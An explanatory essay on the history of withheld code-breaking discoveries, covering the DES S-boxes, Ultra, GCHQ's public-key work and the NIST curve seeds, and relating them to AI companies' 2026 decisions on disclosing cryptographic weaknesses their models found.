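# What the history of classified cryptanalysis teaches about withholding AI-discovered vulnerabilities

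## What does it mean to withhold a vulnerability?

A vulnerability is a defect in software or a cipher that lets someone do what the system should prevent. Withholding one means keeping its details from the public, from the people who could fix it, or from both. States have withheld vulnerabilities for as long as they have had code-breaking agencies. In 2026 AI companies had to decide whether to withhold vulnerabilities too, because their models had become good enough at programming and mathematics to find flaws that human experts had missed.

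Someone who finds a weakness in something millions of people depend on, such as the encryption on their bank's website, has to decide whom to tell. The maker is the obvious choice, but may need months to fix the flaw or may have gone out of business. A public announcement reaches every user and every criminal on the same day. The finder's own government might warn people, or it might prefer to use the flaw. *Why We Wrote This Guide*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, reduces the process to two questions. The finder keeps asking what step to take next and whom else to inform, and stops once no useful step is left and everyone who needs to know has heard.

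The stakes of withholding a vulnerability vary widely. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes effects ranging from learning someone's private email address to taking control of a computer to causing bodily injury. Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that hides information from outsiders, are among the more serious because so many systems depend on it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi among its everyday uses, and cars and city power grids among the less visible ones.

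### The vocabulary

An exploit is a working tool that makes use of a vulnerability. One person can know that a program mishandles a certain kind of input without having built an exploit for it, and another can run a bought exploit without understanding the flaw. A proof of concept falls between knowing about a flaw and having a working exploit. It is an example attack that a finder writes to show that the flaw is real. Much of the argument about disclosure is over whether to release that example along with the warning.

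A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to work on a patch (The Washington Times, 2017). Once the maker learns of the flaw, it is no longer a zero-day, but it remains dangerous until users install a patch. The time between a patch's release and its installation is the patch gap. A patch can help attackers during that gap, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed.

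Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. Cryptanalysts call a cipher "broken" if there is an attack that takes less computing power than its designers claimed, even when the attack still needs more than anybody has, and this usage misleads outsiders. So a cryptanalytic secret may be a practical means of reading messages today, or an early sign that a cipher will become insecure sooner than its users expect.

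### Patching a program, replacing an algorithm

Most vulnerabilities are mistakes in a particular piece of software, and the software's maker fixes them. CERT/CC's staff report that makers and researchers of laptops and servers have settled into a fairly reasonable routine, in which the researcher gives the maker time to fix the flaw before publishing it. Companies that run their software on their own machines can often fix it quickly for most customers. Flaws in cheap internet-connected devices are harder to fix because somebody may have to replace the hardware, and often nobody does. According to TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure*, most vendors recommend a 90-day deadline for a fix, as does Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, although researchers still disagree about how long is reasonable.

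A mathematical weakness is a flaw in a cryptographic algorithm itself. Every program that implements the algorithm has the weakness, even if its programmers made no mistakes, and patching one program does not fix the others. It is also unclear whom a finder should notify. CERT/CC's staff faced a similar problem outside cryptography when they had to publish a warning that carefully altered inputs can fool any classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The inventors of gradient descent could not repair anyone's product, and nobody had a list of the developers who had used it.

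Ciphers are somewhat better off because standards bodies maintain them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards in the United States, can retire an algorithm and name a successor. But banks, phone makers, hospitals and web companies each have to install the successor themselves in every system that uses the old algorithm, and both ends of a connection have to support the new one before either can drop the old.

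The replacement of the web's cryptography, now under way, shows how long such a change can take. Most of the web relies on two older families of algorithms, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer would defeat both, so the world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines it as a family of algorithms built to withstand such machines. The move was planned to take years, but in December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" it. Even AI companies that had decided to hurry, and that have more engineers than most hospitals, set a target of the first half of 2027 for their own systems.

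A software patch keeps out future intruders, which is usually enough, but a new cipher does not protect messages that an adversary recorded under the old one and kept. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

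A finder who keeps a flaw secret while the maker writes a patch has to do so for about three months, but one who waits for the world to replace a broken algorithm has to keep the secret for years, while others interested in the same mathematics may find the break themselves. Defenders have more to gain from the longer secrecy, but it also has many more chances to fail.

### What the finder can do

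There are roughly five courses open:

- Publish everything at once, method included. The maker gets no advance notice, or less than a day of it.
- Tell the maker privately, and publish after a fix or a deadline. This is coordinated disclosure.
- Warn people that something is weak and what to do about it, but keep the method secret.
- Keep quiet and use the flaw. When a state does this, it *retains* the flaw.
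- Keep quiet and leave the flaw unused.

Some security researchers have always defended "full disclosure", or publishing everything about a flaw at once. They argue that potential victims ought to know as much as their attackers, and that makers fix flaws faster under public scrutiny. Some open-source projects treat flaws in their own code this way so that as many people as possible can review the fix. CERT/CC's staff think that publishing before a remedy exists mostly exposes the public to attack, and they regard coordinated disclosure as the best balance. Coordinated disclosure still puts some of the same pressure on makers, because the finder may publish if the two cannot agree on a date.

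People used to call the private approach "responsible disclosure", and some still do. CERT/CC advises against the phrase because each side claims it. Makers think it is irresponsible to publish a vulnerability before there is a patch, while finders think it is irresponsible for makers to take so long to produce one. Customers, who have to install the patch, want to know who is responsible for protecting them.

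CERT/CC's staff use the term limited disclosure for a warning that leaves out the method. Its usual purpose is to delay attackers until users have a fix in place, so it only makes sense when the people who hear the warning can act on it. A precise warning helps defenders see what to replace, but it also helps rivals see where to look. A vague one protects the method better, but defenders have to guess what is affected and outsiders can't check that the danger is real. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies chose a vague warning in December 2026, when they announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use but named no algorithm.

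CERT/CC's list has only one entry for silence, "no disclosure", which some makers prefer and companies sometimes enforce by contract. The list has no entry for using the flaw, presumably because it is written for people who want flaws fixed. In contrast, *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson, 2017) describes the American government's decision as a choice between notifying the vendor and temporarily using the flaw. Outsiders cannot find out how long "temporarily" lasts.

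Someone who withholds a vulnerability may exploit it or leave it unused. Either way, users of the product still have the flaw and no fix is coming. Exploiting it yields intelligence or a military effect, but each use gives the target a chance to notice the tool and copy it. Leaving it unused brings no direct benefit, but makes some sense when no repair exists and any hint would help an attacker more than a defender. It is also the default while the holder is still deciding what to do.

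### Who is holding it

The five courses look different depending on who is choosing. An intelligence agency that wants to exploit a flaw benefits only while the flaw stays open, so its secrecy works against repair. It withholds the flaw from the maker above all, because once the maker finds out, the agency loses the ability to exploit it, even if the public never learns of it.

An AI company that fears misuse wants the vulnerability fixed, so it keeps the method secret only while people are exposed, and it can still urge everyone to upgrade. In a joint statement, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI took this approach to mathematical weaknesses they had found (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government, urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and declined to publish their methods. Unlike a human cryptanalyst, an AI company has the model that produced the finding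 as well as the finding itself. Keeping the write-up secret achieves little if a thief can take the model or a customer can ask it the same question, so the companies also tightened security around their strongest models and added safeguards against requests for new attacks.

Governments also ask or order others to keep quiet. China has done so by regulation since September 2021. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a company must report a vulnerability in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not share details with organisations abroad other than the maker, or publish them before a fix is available. Much of this resembles coordinated disclosure, except that a ministry learns of each flaw sooner than most makers could repair it. In the United States the pressure has been less formal. VandeHei (2026),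 in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause their work on the mathematics behind encryption, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. Such a pause goes further than withholding a flaw because it stops people from finding one.

These roles overlap in practice, and much of the distrust comes from that overlap. A company that reports a weakness to its government in good faith may be handing it to an agency that breaks codes. If an official then asks for silence, the company cannot easily tell whether the official wants time for the repair, time to use the flaw, or both.

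### Nobody but us

The NSA both breaks codes and advises the public on which codes to use, partly because the people best able to judge a cipher are those who spend their careers attacking ciphers. These two jobs conflicted less when adversaries used their own equipment, because American cryptanalysts could attack Soviet machines without making Americans less safe. Now, as Buchanan points out in *Nobody But Us*, friends and adversaries rely on the same software platforms and security mechanisms. An agency that leaves a vulnerability in a common phone to spy on a foreign general also leaves it in its own citizens' phones. Buchanan quotes David Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, as saying that disagreement over these competing interests recurs at every level of government, to the point where "the NSA cannot agree with itself".

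The agency has dealt with this problem through a doctrine called NOBUS, for "nobody but us". The Hoover Institution, which published Buchanan's paper, summarises it as targeting communications by methods that only the United States has. The test is whether anybody else could use the flaw. If exploiting it takes a supercomputer, a secret number, or a place on the network that no rival occupies, then leaving it open puts the public at little risk, because only the agency can use it. If a competent criminal could exploit it, the agency should get it fixed.

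The standard objection to NOBUS ("nobody but us") is that others can find whatever the NSA finds. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on national security law, granted that some evidence supports this but argued that the critics' examples show only that particular NOBUS judgments were wrong. On this view, the real technical question is how long the exclusive access will last. That seems right, but it makes each NOBUS judgment a time-limited forecast that the agency is badly placed to check. The agency knows what it can do itself, but it has to estimate the abilities of foreign agencies from whatever it learns about them, and they are trying just as hard to hide those abilities. It also benefits from concluding that nobody else has access.

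### How a secret ends, and what nobody can count

The holder of a secret flaw can lose exclusive knowledge of it through a leak or through rediscovery. In a leak, the flaw or a tool that exploits it is stolen, disclosed by an insider, or captured while in use. A leak can give a finished exploit to people who could never have built it, as happened in 2017 with EternalBlue, an NSA tool for attacking Microsoft Windows. In rediscovery, someone else finds the same flaw independently. Because nothing is taken from the holder, there is no breach to detect, and the holder may believe for years that no one else knows about the flaw.

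Any estimate of how often these things happen has to rely on a record with a large part missing. Leaks become public when someone publishes the tools or attacks with them. Code-breaking successes become public when the agency responsible chooses to declassify them, usually long afterwards and seldom to its own embarrassment. Two important groups of cases leave no public trace: secrets that held until the product fell out of use, which would count in favour of withholding, and secrets that a rival also found and quietly exploited, which would count against it. These omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

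Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the last American code-breaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, and that outsiders have no idea what the NSA's mathematicians have achieved in the eight decades since. That is a little too strong, since the agency released its VENONA decrypts of wartime Soviet messages in 1995 and did much of that work after the war, but the gap is real. He adds that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026. As he understands it, the people who have been told about those weaknesses are sworn to secrecy.

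The public also cannot calculate how often withheld tools leak, because it learns of only some leaks and does not know how many tools an agency has held. Suppose that five tools have leaked. If the agency held fifty, one in ten leaked, which is a strong argument against holding any. If it held a thousand, the rate is one in two hundred. The best-known attempt to estimate the NSA's stock comes from the researcher Jason Healey, who used interviews, public documents and budgets. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reported that he had assumed the stock was hundreds of flaws but concluded, with "moderate confidence", that it was probably dozens. Even an exact count of the current stock would not give the leak rate, which depends on how many flaws the agency has held over all the years in which one could have leaked.

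## What did the secret behind the DES S-boxes protect, and what did it cost?

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, is one of the few cases where the public now knows most of the history of a cryptanalytic secret. IBM's designers had strengthened the cipher against an attack that almost nobody outside IBM and the NSA knew about. They kept quiet about it at the NSA's request, so many cryptographers suspected them of hiding a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the agency read messages. Sixteen years passed before academics published the attack themselves and saw that the designers had defended against it.

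### A cipher for cash machines

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages that pass between a cash machine and the bank's central computer. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes how a thief who tapped the line could record the message that tells the machine to pay out, then resend it until the machine was empty. Coppersmith was on the IBM team that designed a cipher to protect these messages, starting from Lucifer, an earlier cipher by their colleague Horst Feistel.

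The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, also wanted a cipher, one that would protect unclassified federal data and that companies could use. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a later account of the project, armies kept their ciphers secret and few people in universities or companies knew much about encryption. NBS planned to publish every detail of the standard, so its security would have to depend only on each user's secret key.

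NBS asked the NSA to help judge the candidates and invited proposals in May 1973, then asked again in August 1974 because it had received few replies. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports a talk by Dickie George, who had worked on one of the NSA's evaluation teams. He said that two of the three submissions from the second call were acceptable, but that managing the keys for one of them would have been "horrendous", which left IBM's. NBS published IBM's design for comment in March 1975, approved it in November 1976 and issued it as a federal standard in January 1977.

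### What the S-boxes do

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key, repeating the same steps sixteen times. Each time, it mixes part of the key into half of the block, passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes (short for substitution boxes), and combines the output with the other half. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. IBM made the tables as large as it could while still fitting the cipher on a single chip with 1974 technology.

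Everything in DES except the S-boxes only moves bits around or adds them together. Without them, anyone who had some messages and their encrypted versions could write a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. The cipher's security therefore depends on the numbers in the S-box tables, and even tables that look random can have a pattern that helps an attacker. NBS published the tables, but IBM did not say how it had chosen the numbers.

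The participants disagree about who chose the S-boxes. Alan Konheim, one of the IBM designers, recalled that the team sent its S-boxes to Washington and got back different ones. Walter Tuchman, who led the team, insisted that the NSA had dictated nothing. George said in 2011 that "we had to change the S-boxes" so that they would withstand practical attacks. He had spent a year going through the NSA's old documents and found that its teams' notes conflicted too.

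### What the critics suspected

Two of the most prominent critics were Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University. In 1976 they had published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. They objected to the unexplained S-boxes and the short key.

NBS held two workshops to answer the critics, the second on the mathematics of DES. The published report on the second workshop lists the "non-random structure of the S-boxes" among the potential weaknesses participants discussed. The participants were right that the S-boxes were not random, but they had no way to learn that the structure was there to stop an attack. When they asked for the design criteria, IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked the company not to discuss in public.

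The objection to the key was easier to argue about, because anyone could do the arithmetic. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. Trying them all is called brute force, and each extra bit doubles the work. At the first workshop, in August 1976, NBS officials said that their existing machines would need 17,000 years. Most participants thought that a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try every key in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. These machines would have been too expensive for an ordinary thief but not for a government.

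Relations got worse in July 1977, when an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the professional body that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing work on cryptography might violate arms export rules. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in Stanford's alumni magazine that the university's lawyer then advised two of Hellman's students not to present their research at a conference that October, in case they were prosecuted. Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him on stage.

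The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had its staff investigate, and in April 1978 it published *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, a short summary of their classified study. The summary cleared the agency of most of the charges. The staff concluded that Meyer had acted on his own, that IBM had invented the algorithm and made all the decisions about it, and that the NSA "did not tamper with the design". They also wrote that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Most of the scientists they consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years.

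As far as anyone can now tell, the committee's summary was right that nobody had sabotaged the S-boxes. But it did little to quiet the critics, who couldn't check the claim because the evidence stayed classified.

### The bargain over the key

In a 1979 speech, NSA director Bobby Ray Inman called the allegation that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs compared that speech with an internal NSA history declassified thirty years later. According to the history, the NSA had tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. Brute-forcing a 64-bit key takes 256 times as much work as brute-forcing a 56-bit key, and 65,536 times as much as brute-forcing a 48-bit key.

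The internal history also describes a disagreement over whether the NSA should help NBS at all. One side held that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading other countries'. After the agency decided to help, its officials discussed how to limit the damage to their intelligence work. They saw an advantage in a single influential standard because it might drive competing ciphers out of the market and leave the agency with fewer to worry about.

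Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA had wanted a level of encryption that would protect people and companies against everyone except a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort. This was a NOBUS ("nobody but us") judgment about the length of the key. The NSA wanted to be sure that no attack on DES was better than trying every key, and it pushed for a key length at which only a rich government could do that.

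That judgment held only while computers were expensive. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key by brute force in 56 hours. Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* puts the cost at 220,000 dollars and eWeek's *We Owe Much to DES* puts it at 250,000, both roughly a fiftieth of what most participants had estimated in 1976. By then the standard had been in force for 21 years, about twice as long as the Senate's scientists had been willing to vouch for. George said the evaluation teams had made no provision for lengthening the key because nobody on them had expected the standard to last that long.

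Users who were worried about the length of the key could work around it because it was public, which they could not have done with a weakness they had never heard of. According to Schneier, academics proposed triple DES, which used the same mathematics with a longer key, in 1985. More cautious users had switched to it years before the 1998 machine.

### The attack IBM could not mention

Cryptographers now call the secret differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way and follows how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. The unknown key hides a single message's intermediate values almost from the start, but the cipher mixes the same key into both messages in a pair, so that step leaves the difference between them unchanged. What happens to the difference next depends on the S-boxes. If certain input differences tend to produce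 certain output differences, the attacker can predict the results better than chance, and the successful predictions reveal something about the key.

The defence is to choose S-boxes that make the predictions unreliable. Coppersmith published IBM's rules in 1994. One required that changing a single input bit always change at least two output bits. Another allowed a given input difference at most a one-in-four chance of producing any particular output difference. Each S-box that the difference reaches therefore cuts the attacker's odds by a factor of roughly four or more, if the S-boxes are treated as independent. IBM arranged the connections between the S-boxes so that any difference would spread to many of them.

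The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990 and then applied it to DES. They estimated that breaking the full cipher would take about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key. Cryptographers counted this as a break because it is fewer than the 2⁵⁶ keys a brute-force search might have to try. But Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible, because the victim's equipment would have to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen messages, whereas an attacker can try keys on their own computers.

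Biham and Shamir noticed that DES was surprisingly strong against their technique, and that small changes to the cipher would have made it much weaker. Random S-boxes would have done far worse than IBM's. Coppersmith then confirmed what many people had guessed, that the IBM team had known about the technique by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed the S-boxes to resist it.

He also explained why the team kept quiet. The attack worked against many ciphers, and anyone who read the design rules could have worked out what they were for. After discussions with the NSA, the team concluded that publishing the rules would weaken the "competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography. Tuchman remembered the agency asking IBM to stamp its documents confidential. The team numbered the copies and locked them in safes.

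### Who gained from the silence

People who used DES benefited greatly from IBM's hardening of the S-boxes against differential cryptanalysis. Without it, the cipher would have been exposed to anyone who discovered the attack, and users would have learned of the weakness only when somebody published it. But this protection didn't depend on secrecy, because DES would have been just as strong if IBM had published its reasons for choosing those S-boxes.

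The silence protected the NSA's chance of using the attack on other people's ciphers. The public cannot know how much intelligence that produced. The attack is hard for an eavesdropper to use, because an eavesdropper can record a target's messages but seldom choose them. Coppersmith still considered it a very powerful tool, and it needs much less data against weaker ciphers than against DES.

Publishing the secret in 1977 would have exposed few people, because hardly any civilians were using encryption then, which is why NBS had struggled to find candidates. The danger to people already using weak ciphers is a serious argument for silence in general, but it was not a strong one at the time. Publication would also have warned later designers, who kept building ciphers without that warning for as long as the secret lasted.

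NTT, the Japanese telephone company, published FEAL in 1987 as an alternative to DES that would run faster in software. Bert den Boer broke it the following year by comparing the encryptions of related messages, which is part of how differential cryptanalysis works. NTT raised the number of rounds from four to eight, researchers broke that version too, and the recommended number eventually rose to 32. NTT's designers had made a mistake that IBM learned to avoid thirteen years before FEAL came out. It's hard to say how much practical harm this did, since anyone secretly reading FEAL traffic would have had no reason to announce it.

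FEAL also helped to end the secret, because it gave researchers a weak cipher to practise on. By Coppersmith's account, Sean Murphy published the method first, in a 1990 attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon afterwards. Biham and Shamir had been working on it since 1988, so at least three groups reached all or part of the idea within about two years. DES also helped to end the secret. According to Schneier, the first academic cryptographers started their careers by trying to break DES or to understand what the NSA had changed. Some of them worked out several of IBM's unpublished rules just by studying the tables.

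After April 1978, anyone could read in a Senate document that the NSA's tests of DES had revealed something sensitive, and could examine the finished cipher. Outsiders still took about a decade to work out what the NSA had wanted to hide. That is some evidence that a warning without a method does not always reveal the method. But few people outside governments were looking in 1978, so the case is weaker evidence about a field with thousands of researchers.

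The secret review also failed to protect DES against linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. The technique looks for places where a cipher behaves almost like a set of simple equations. It needs about 2⁴³ messages to break DES, roughly a twentieth of what the differential attack needs, and the attacker has to know what the messages say but does not have to choose them. IBM's rules included a check for this kind of weakness, but it was not strict enough to stop Matsui's attack. The NSA may not have known about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it may have known and not told IBM. Outside reviewers might have spotted the gap in 1977 if they had been allowed to see the design rules.

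The NSA's leaders later had second thoughts about their priorities. Inman had feared that public research on encryption would cut off the agency's sources, so he set up a voluntary system, which lasted about a decade, in which researchers submitted their papers for review before publishing them. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had feared because foreign governments had adopted the new encryption more slowly than he expected. He had also come to share Hellman's concern about poorly protected companies, citing the theft of part of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet. If he could decide again, he said, he would ask how quickly strong encryption could reach the people who needed it.

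### Suspicion without a backdoor

Outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had strengthened the cipher or sabotaged it. In either case, the S-boxes would have had a pattern, the NSA would have been involved, and IBM would have refused to explain. An assurance from the agency could not resolve the question, because it would have said the same thing if it had been lying.

The suspicion carried over to later standards. In the early 1990s NIST proposed a method, developed by the NSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recount in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of RSA, a rival method, accused the NSA of building in a backdoor. The accusers had a product to defend, but the NSA's secrecy made the accusation easy to believe. When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it held an open international competition, which helped win over people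 who had distrusted DES.

But NIST did not choose the elliptic curves in its 2000 digital signature standard that way. A standard scrambling function turned an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, into part of each curve's definition, which was supposed to stop anyone from picking a curve with a special property. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. Cryptographers pointed out that the agency could have tried seed after seed until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. They had reason to be wary, as Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) says, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

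The doubt would have been easy to avoid. In 2005 a project called Brainpool published curves with seeds taken from the digits of π and e, which nobody could suspect it of having chosen for a hidden purpose. The only explanation for the NIST seeds was a story that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated the curves, had scrambled joke sentences along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in 2023, and later that year Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a prize to anyone who could find the sentences.

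According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the story about the sentences. Claude solved it in under half an hour. Solinas's team had used a random number generator of the kind that comes with many operating systems, started from the computer's clock on various days in 1997 and 1998, and had not used any sentences. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds.

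The result also limits how much choice the NSA could have had. The most worrying method that critics had described required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculates that the agency would have had barely 2³⁰ options, about a trillion times too few, even if it had picked its clock times freely within those two years and then taken any of the first sixteen suitable results. The program produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, which remains unexplained. Valsorda suspects a mundane cause, such as a bug, and his allowance of sixteen results is large enough to cover the difference.

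Most specialists already trusted the curves, partly because decades of public research had found nothing wrong with them. The harm was mainly to everyone else's confidence in sound encryption, which was part of why Valsorda offered the prize. The NSA's refusal to explain the DES S-boxes protected a real secret, but there seems to have been no secret behind the curves, and publishing a few lines of code in 2000 would have settled the question. By the time anyone asked seriously, the people involved had misremembered the method and could not find the records. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival, although preparations are under way to replace both with post-quantum cryptography.

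## How long did agencies keep other code-breaking discoveries secret?

The secret behind DES lasted about sixteen years. People who believe that intelligence agencies are decades ahead of university cryptographers often cite it, but it is only one case. Other secrets that have come out since differ a good deal in what the agency was hiding and how the public found out. A secret's duration can be measured as the time before outsiders made the same discovery or the time before they learned that an agency had made it first. For the mathematics that later secured online banking and shopping, the first period was three to seven years and the second was more than twenty.

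### Ultra

During the Second World War the German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that scrambled letters through a set of rotating wheels. Ultra was the British code name for the intelligence gained by breaking Enigma and other important enemy ciphers. David Kahn, a historian of codes, pointed out in a December 1974 review of the first popular book on Ultra that Polish mathematicians had solved the German army's Enigma in the 1930s, with help from documents that a German employee had sold to French intelligence. In July 1939, weeks before the war, the Poles gave reconstructed machines to the French and the British.

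Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, estimated how much reading Enigma messages helped the Allies. He had served at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, and later led the official history. Bletchley read some Enigma messages regularly from spring 1940, but by his account they made little difference for another year. From June 1941 it also read the German navy's messages, so the Admiralty could steer convoys around the U-boats, which saved about 350 ships by December. When the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic in autumn 1942, they were using a new key that Bletchley could not break. Allied losses rose sharply until Bletchley broke it in December.

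Hinsley argued that without Ultra the Allies might have had to put off the invasion of France from 1944 to 1946, but he rejected the claim that Ultra had won the war. He estimated that it saved one year for certain and perhaps two, according to the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*. He also admitted that working out how a war would have gone without something is a dubious exercise.

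During the war, secrecy was easy to justify because the Germans could have changed their ciphers at any time. In *Policing the Past*, Aldrich (2004) used British government files to explain why Britain kept the secret after 1945. GCHQ, as the code-breaking agency was now called, wanted to protect its methods for use against "future enemies". It also feared that Germans would say they had not been "well and fairly beaten", and that the myths of betrayal which had helped the far right after 1918 would return. In July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee told the military chiefs that the existence of intelligence from code-breaking should "NEVER be disclosed".

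Officials thought locking up the files would not be enough, because they expected historians to compare German and British documents and notice that Allied commanders had reacted too quickly to be relying on spies. So the government recruited official historians, told them the secret and ordered them to write their histories without revealing it. It also vetted the memoirs of ministers and generals. Churchill agreed to paraphrase telegrams in his own war history because GCHQ worried that the exact wording would help Soviet code-breakers.

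The plan kept Ultra secret for far longer than officials had thought possible, even though tens of thousands of people had worked on it and the related deception schemes. A Polish author described the breaking of Enigma in a 1967 book, but hardly anyone noticed. A year later Donald McLachlan had to remove every mention of Ultra from his book on naval intelligence, and he marked the gaps with asterisks. The secret became widely known only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, the air force officer who had distributed the decrypts, published *The Ultra Secret*. In *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, Deutsch was astonished by how little historians had speculated beforehand.

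By then the government was preparing to release some of the records and had commissioned its own history. The danger had faded, but officials were also thinking of their reputation. In 1968 Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who had worked inside British intelligence, had published memoirs that made his former colleagues look incompetent, and officials wanted credit for their work in the war. They proposed to tell the public what intelligence had achieved, but not how.

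Because of the secrecy, historians spent thirty years writing books that left out a main cause of the events they described, and the Poles went without credit. The first revelations were also unreliable. Winterbotham, writing partly from memory, said that Ultra had guided the fighters in the Battle of Britain. Hinsley, who had access to the records, found "no substance" in such claims.

A more serious charge is that the silence misled Enigma's later users. Kahn wrote that Britain had collected leftover Enigmas and sold them to newly independent countries, and could presumably read their messages. Many books repeat the story, but ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* found no evidence for it. No source names the countries or the models, and almost none of the machines in museums and auctions come from Africa or the Middle East. When the question came up after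 a talk, the many Enigma experts there knew only of thirty machines that had gone to Israel and one from Argentina. The story may still be true.

### GCHQ's public-key cryptography

GCHQ's other famous secret was a way to encrypt messages without sharing a secret key beforehand. Ordinary ciphers require the sender and recipient to share such a key, and in the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to distribute all the keys they needed. James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everybody, himself included, thought this was unavoidable. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it at their own end. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, even though the callers had agreed on nothing in advance.

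Ellis realised that this works because the recipient takes part in the encryption, and he proved that written messages could be encrypted the same way. His proof, which GCHQ circulated internally in January 1970, treated encryption as looking up entries in tables too large to use in practice. It showed that such a system was possible but not how to build one.

Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says he did most of the work in one evening at home, and that it helped not to know how many colleagues had already failed. The recipient chooses two large primes, keeps them secret and gives out their product. Anybody can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it takes the primes, which are hard to recover from the product. Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also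 worked at GCHQ, added a second method in January 1974. Williamson later found a simpler one, in which two people arrive at a shared secret by exchanging numbers in the open.

Outsiders caught up quickly. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the general idea, along with what was essentially Williamson's simpler method. Williamson had not written up that method until August 1976, three months before their main paper appeared, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote up the scheme that became RSA, which differed from Cocks's only in detail. GCHQ had therefore been about six and a half years ahead on the general idea and three and a half years ahead on RSA.

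GCHQ made almost no use of its lead. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, but the agency concluded that the special hardware would cost too much, and Cocks still thinks that was right at the time. GCHQ also doubted the mathematics. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) quotes a paper in which Williamson wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. He could only ask people with the right clearance, while a university researcher could have asked anyone.

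Campbell thinks the secrecy did harm. A leading American designer of systems for verifying arms-control treaties first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and immediately started work on using them. By 1986 the United States was running RSA inside monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. If GCHQ had published in 1973, such equipment might have arrived sooner, but by no more than the three or four years that outsiders took to find the method themselves. Companies had little use for public-key cryptography in the 1970s, for the same reason that GCHQ did not build it.

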